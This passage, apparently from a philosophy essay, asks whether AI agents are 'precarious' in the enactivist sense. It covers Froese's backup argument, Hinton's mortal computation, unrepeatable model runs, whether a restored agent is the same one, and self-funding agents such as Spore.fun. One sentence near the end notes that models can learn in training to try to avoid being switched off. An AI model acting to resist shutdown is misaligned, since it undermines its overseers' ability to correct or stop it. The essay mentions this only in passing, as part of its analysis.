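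The result is different for the running process, because the control program acts only when the model has produced text, and the model produces text only when the control program calls it. Without the control program, the model stops after finishing its current reply, and without the model, the control program waits until it times out. Either one alone stops within minutes, although together they might have worked for hours. Calling and replying therefore form a closed, precarious network under Di Paolo's definition.

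One could object that the model's servers would still answer other people's requests, so "producing text" would continue and only "producing text for this task" would stop. The answer depends on how precisely we describe the process, as it did for the squares at a glider's edge.

Even on the more favourable description, the agent is only as precarious as the robot playing swingball. Its activity depends on its own earlier activity, but its weights, notes and computers survive when it stops. It therefore belongs with the machines in Nave's contrast between cells and machines. Widening the system's boundary to include the company that runs the agent raises the same difficulty as it did for the electricity grid.

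### Does a backup rule out precariousness?

Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, demands more than Di Paolo's definition does. He accepts that a virtual agent can disintegrate, but thinks this isn't enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is precarious only if its end would be irrevocable.
2. A virtual agent is nothing more than its formal organisation, which someone can recreate exactly.
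3. The end of a virtual agent is therefore never irrevocable.
4. So a virtual agent is never precarious.

Froese thinks irrevocability explains why anything matters to an organism. An organism can be concerned about its life because it is unique and could lose that life for good. He adds that an organism is always more than any description of it, so recreating its organisation would not bring that organism back.

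The argument concerns what someone could recreate in principle, so it does not require an actual backup. In practice, though, the loss of a model can be final. If every copy of GPT-3's weights disappeared, training the model again would almost certainly produce different weights, and guessing the originals would mean finding the right sequence of about 2.8 trillion bits. The loss would be revocable only in a sense that has little to do with what anyone could recover.

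A stored copy also makes no difference to whether a cell is precarious. Suppose a laboratory has a syn3A cell in warm broth and a molecule-for-molecule copy of it in a freezer. If the cell in the broth loses its metabolism, its ATP runs out and its enzymes deteriorate as fast as they would without the copy. The laboratory can thaw the copy and have a working cell again, but the first cell still needed its metabolism to keep going.

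Biologists already restore bacteria from something like a backup. Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, and his team has frozen samples of them every 500 generations. When the pandemic closed the laboratory in 2020, the team stopped the experiment and later restarted it from frozen bacteria. The samples hold relatives of the cells in the flasks, not exact copies. But if being replaceable made a cell less precarious, freezing a sample would make the bacteria still in the flasks a little less precarious, even though nothing about them had changed.

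For the removal test, a backup is part of the surroundings. It affects what people can do after a system fails, but not what the system needs while it is running.

### Easy copying as a sign

In a better version of the argument, easy copying is only a sign that the agent's form is stable apart from its activity, and that stability counts against the agent. People can copy an agent's weights easily because the weights stay the same whether or not anything is running. Much of a cell's form, such as its supply of ATP and its half-built proteins, exists only because the cell is active. The copied cell is not a counterexample, because its form still depends on its activity.

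The sign is not completely reliable. A laboratory can keep bacteria in a freezer for decades, and a tardigrade can preserve itself by drying out. But in both cases, the form lasts that long only in special conditions that also stop the activity. An agent's weights, by contrast, are equally stable whether it is running or switched off. Something can also be hard to copy without being precarious. Nobody could reproduce a boulder grain by grain, but the boulder does nothing to keep itself in existence.

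For today's agents, the better version seems correct about the weights. An agent cannot maintain its weights if nothing it does affects them. Saved memory is a less clear case. A note's text does not fade, but the note can become wrong, for instance when someone moves a file it refers to. An agent that keeps checking and correcting its notes is countering a kind of decay, much like the digger that re-cuts its channel. However, an agent with outdated notes usually keeps running but works less well, and its weights and control program do not need this upkeep.

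### Mortal and immortal computation

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew a related distinction between immortal and mortal computation, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) sets out in detail. Ordinary processors of the same type carry out the same basic instructions, so a program that runs on one will run on another. Hinton calls such computation immortal because the knowledge in a set of weights survives the hardware. In mortal computation, a system learns to use the unknown peculiarities of one piece of hardware. Its weights are useful only there, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

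Suppose a single connection has to turn a signal of 1 into 1.2. On chip A, the connection delivers only 80% of its setting, so A learns a setting of 1.5. On chip B, it delivers 120%, so B learns a setting of 1. If someone copies A's setting to B, the signal comes out as 1.8 instead of 1.2. An engineer who knew both percentages could correct for the difference, but a real chip might have billions of connections with unknown flaws.

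Engineers might accept this because it could save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the largest savings come from computing with the hardware's own physics instead of imitating it digitally. Chips vary slightly in manufacture, so each network becomes specialised for its own chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) notes that when such hardware fails, the system's quirks disappear too, and suggests that general artificial intelligence may need this kind of computing.

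Kleiner formally defines a computation as immortal if it can be put together from some class of reference computations, and as mortal otherwise. By reference computations he evidently means a fixed set of operations that a whole class of hardware can carry out, such as a processor's instruction set, and by that standard he counts all present AI as immortal. Taken literally, the definition would make every computation immortal, since a computation could serve as its own reference.

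Mortal computation doesn't have to be precarious. If chip A can hold its setting without power, it could spend ten years in a drawer and work as before. Crushing it would destroy the computation for good, but the computation did nothing to keep the chip intact. The copied cell, by contrast, is replaceable but needs its own activity to survive. How many machines can run a program is therefore a separate question from whether the program's activity sustains anything.

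Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, defends a stronger form of mortal computation, in which a system's physical changes directly carry out its thinking. Digital computers suppress small random changes in their transistors, since large ones would corrupt the program. Kiefer thinks living things use such variation to produce their own actions. He infers that if an AI can be copied easily and exactly, so that what it has learned can spread, this conflicts with its being a real agent. But a noisy analogue chip might compute through its own fluctuations without repairing any of its parts. Kiefer also uses fire as a simple illustration of life, so he sets the boundary of life differently from most enactivists.

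### Runs that nobody can repeat

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, including Froese, argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that language models are already mortal to some degree. They point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when users have switched off all deliberate randomness.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Large models split their sums among many processors, which may not always add the numbers in the same order. Karelin and colleagues argue that the network then amplifies these tiny differences until it produces different words. They conclude that the objection that software can be resurrected doesn't apply to such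 a run, because nobody can repeat it exactly.

They also propose testing whether the randomness is essential to the system. The system fails if engineers can remove the randomness without affecting its behaviour. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab reported that a large model had given 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt. After the company changed how it grouped the model's calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. This suggests that the variation was a side effect of fast computing and not essential to the model.

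A run that cannot be repeated can still be easy to restore. The operators can save the context halfway through and continue from there, even if the next words differ from those the agent would otherwise have produced. Being unrepeatable also does not make a process precarious. A roulette wheel never spins exactly the same way twice, but its spinning is not precarious because it does not maintain anything.

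### Is the restored agent the same one?

Froese argues on the assumption that restoring a virtual agent brings back the one that stopped. He discusses an opposing view from the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson, who holds that a particular instance of a living system is lost even if someone recreates its organisation. Gershenson applies this to artificial systems as well as natural ones.

Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's organisation from its structure. Its organisation is the set of relations that makes it a member of its class, while its structure is the parts and relations that make it up. A system can survive large changes to its structure, but it loses its identity if its organisation changes. In *Beyond Disintegration*, Stendera (2023) uses this distinction to ask how much people could alter their bodies and remain themselves. Stendera also asks whether disintegration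 must always mean death, or whether a system could sometimes redefine itself.

Every copy of an agent has the same organisation. If the operators start one backup twice, two agents run at once, and one may finish its task while the other fails. Their shared organisation makes them the same kind of agent, but something else must determine whether they are one individual or two.

Suppose an agent has worked on a project since Monday. Its operators save everything at noon on Wednesday, the computer fails at three o'clock, and they restart the agent from the noon backup.

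If the restored agent is the same individual, it has lost three hours of work, much as a person might lose the memory of an afternoon. The failure was a setback, and the agent's existence would be at stake only if every copy were in danger. This view is harder to defend if the operators start the backup twice, because one individual would then have two futures.

If the restored agent is a new individual, the earlier one ended irrevocably at three o'clock, and Froese's argument no longer rules out that it was precarious. But irrevocable endings would then be extremely common, since operators close sessions and restart programs all the time. They would also be weak evidence of precariousness, because each playing of a recorded song ends irrevocably too.

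The removal test gives the same result whether the restored agent is the original or a new one. During a run, calling and replying depend on each other, but the weights depend on neither. The agent's identity does affect how much a failure destroys, which may matter a great deal to anyone who thinks an agent can have interests.

The answer also depends on which part we treat as the individual. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say whether "the system" is the text, the operations on it or the hardware. If the individual is the model, a retired model whose weights Anthropic has kept is only paused. If the individual is a single run, keeping the weights preserves the run's starting point but not the run itself. A revived tardigrade has the same body as before, so it is easier to call it the same animal.

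### What enactivists say about language models

In 2024 Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued that language models lack three features of human language: embodiment, participation with others, and precariousness. People who speak have vulnerable bodies and relationships to look after, whereas a model has nothing at risk when it produces text. They think treating a model's output as human language is as mistaken as expecting to learn how hummingbirds fly by studying an airliner.

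Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar verdict by testing language models against three conditions for agency:

- An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual. They find that people and tools maintain the model instead.
- It must have norms that arise from its own need to survive. They say that ChatGPT operates without such precariousness and gets its goals from outside.
- It must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They think a model mostly reacts to prompts, but that memory, planning and tools bring it partway towards this condition.

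They conclude that a model is a kind of automaton, which they call a "library-that-talks".

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it, but models that reason at length before answering now often correct themselves partway through. Agents also work for long periods without a new human prompt. These changes strengthen the case that agents meet their third condition but do little for the other two, because an agent that works well for a whole day still does nothing to keep its weights in existence.

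Froese has changed his position most. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, he, Durt and Fuchs opposed the idea that language models understand what they write. By 2025 he thought the models' success had left enactivists with a dilemma, which he set out in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. Enactivists had long held that fluent language requires sense-making, the meaningful perspective of a living being, so they had to accept either that language models are sense-makers without a living body or that fluent language does not require sense-making.

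Froese chooses to call them a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. He worries that if competence can exist without a perspective, enactivists can no longer claim that human thinking depends on lived experience. This doesn't obviously follow. Human language could depend on lived experience even if a machine produces similar sentences by other means, just as birds need muscles to fly although airliners don't. An enactivist can accept that fluent language doesn't require sense-making and still hold that people use language to make sense of things.

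Froese's own choice creates a problem for the account he gave in 2017. If a language model is a sense-maker without being precarious, precariousness cannot be necessary for sense-making. He could avoid this problem by arguing that language models are precarious in some way, as his work with Karelin suggests, but unrepeatable runs are weak support for that. Otherwise, precariousness might explain only why things matter to living beings, not why anything could matter to any being.

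### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some programmers have tried to give software something to lose by making it pay for its own computing. In Spore.fun, an experiment begun in late 2024, each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and uses the income to rent a server. Successful agents can create offspring with altered instructions, and agents that run out of money must shut down. The agents run in a protected part of the hardware, where even the server's owner should not be able to read their secret keys.

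In February 2026 a company called Conway Research released the Automaton, an agent that pays for its computing from a digital wallet. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

Suppose such an agent has $60, spends $3 a day and earns $2 a day. It will run out of money in 60 days. If it cuts its costs to $1.50 a day by switching to another model and still earns $2, its balance will rise. Making such a switch is close to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity.

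The agent also passes the literal removal test. It has to run to earn, earn to pay, and pay to run. If its earnings stop but the payment rule and everything else stay the same, an agent with $60 that spends $3 a day will stop after 20 days.

However, the rule comes from outside and doesn't make the agent's parts depend on one another in any new way. A dairy cow is under a similar rule if her farmer will slaughter her when she stops giving milk. The rule makes her survival depend on her milk, but she would be precarious without it, because her cells need one another every second. The agent, by contrast, could run for as long as the computers did if the server's owner dropped the rule about payment.

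The payments reflect a real cost, since somebody has to supply the computers' electricity. But the owner can waive the bill, while nobody can exempt a cell from needing ATP. An agent's files also stay intact when it runs out of money, so it could continue from where it stopped if a supporter paid the bill the next morning. The owner could make the end final by deleting every file, but then the agent would be gone because the owner destroyed it, not because it fell apart when its own activity stopped.

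Trying to avoid being switched off is also not evidence that an agent is precarious, because a model can learn to do this in training whether or not any of its processes depend on one another.

### What a software system would need

A software system would come closer to passing the stricter version of the test if its weights faded unless it used them. For example, an analogue chip could store each weight as an electric charge with a half-life of one day, so that less than 1% of the charge would be left after a week without renewal. If using a weight correctly also restored it, the system would keep its skills only by practising them. If it stopped practising, it would lose the weights it needs to practise.

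The system's own work, not a separate circuit like the memory controller, would have to renew the charges in the computer's memory. This renewal would also have to depend on the system's particular skills. If any activity could renew the charges, those skills would play no part in keeping the system going.

The chip could be precarious even if it had a backup. An engineer could measure all its charges and later load them into a second chip, and the first chip's weights would still fade if it stopped practising. This follows from the case of the copied cell, and it means that a precarious system could be immortal in Hinton's sense.

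Nave would still object, as she would to the rewired memory controller, that the chip survives. To meet her condition, the system would have to depend on parts that wear out soon after it stops working, and to make or repair those parts itself. It might use robots to build new chips, but the robots would also need repairs, as would the machines that made their parts. Such a system could still run programs, but its maintenance would consist mostly of manufacturing.
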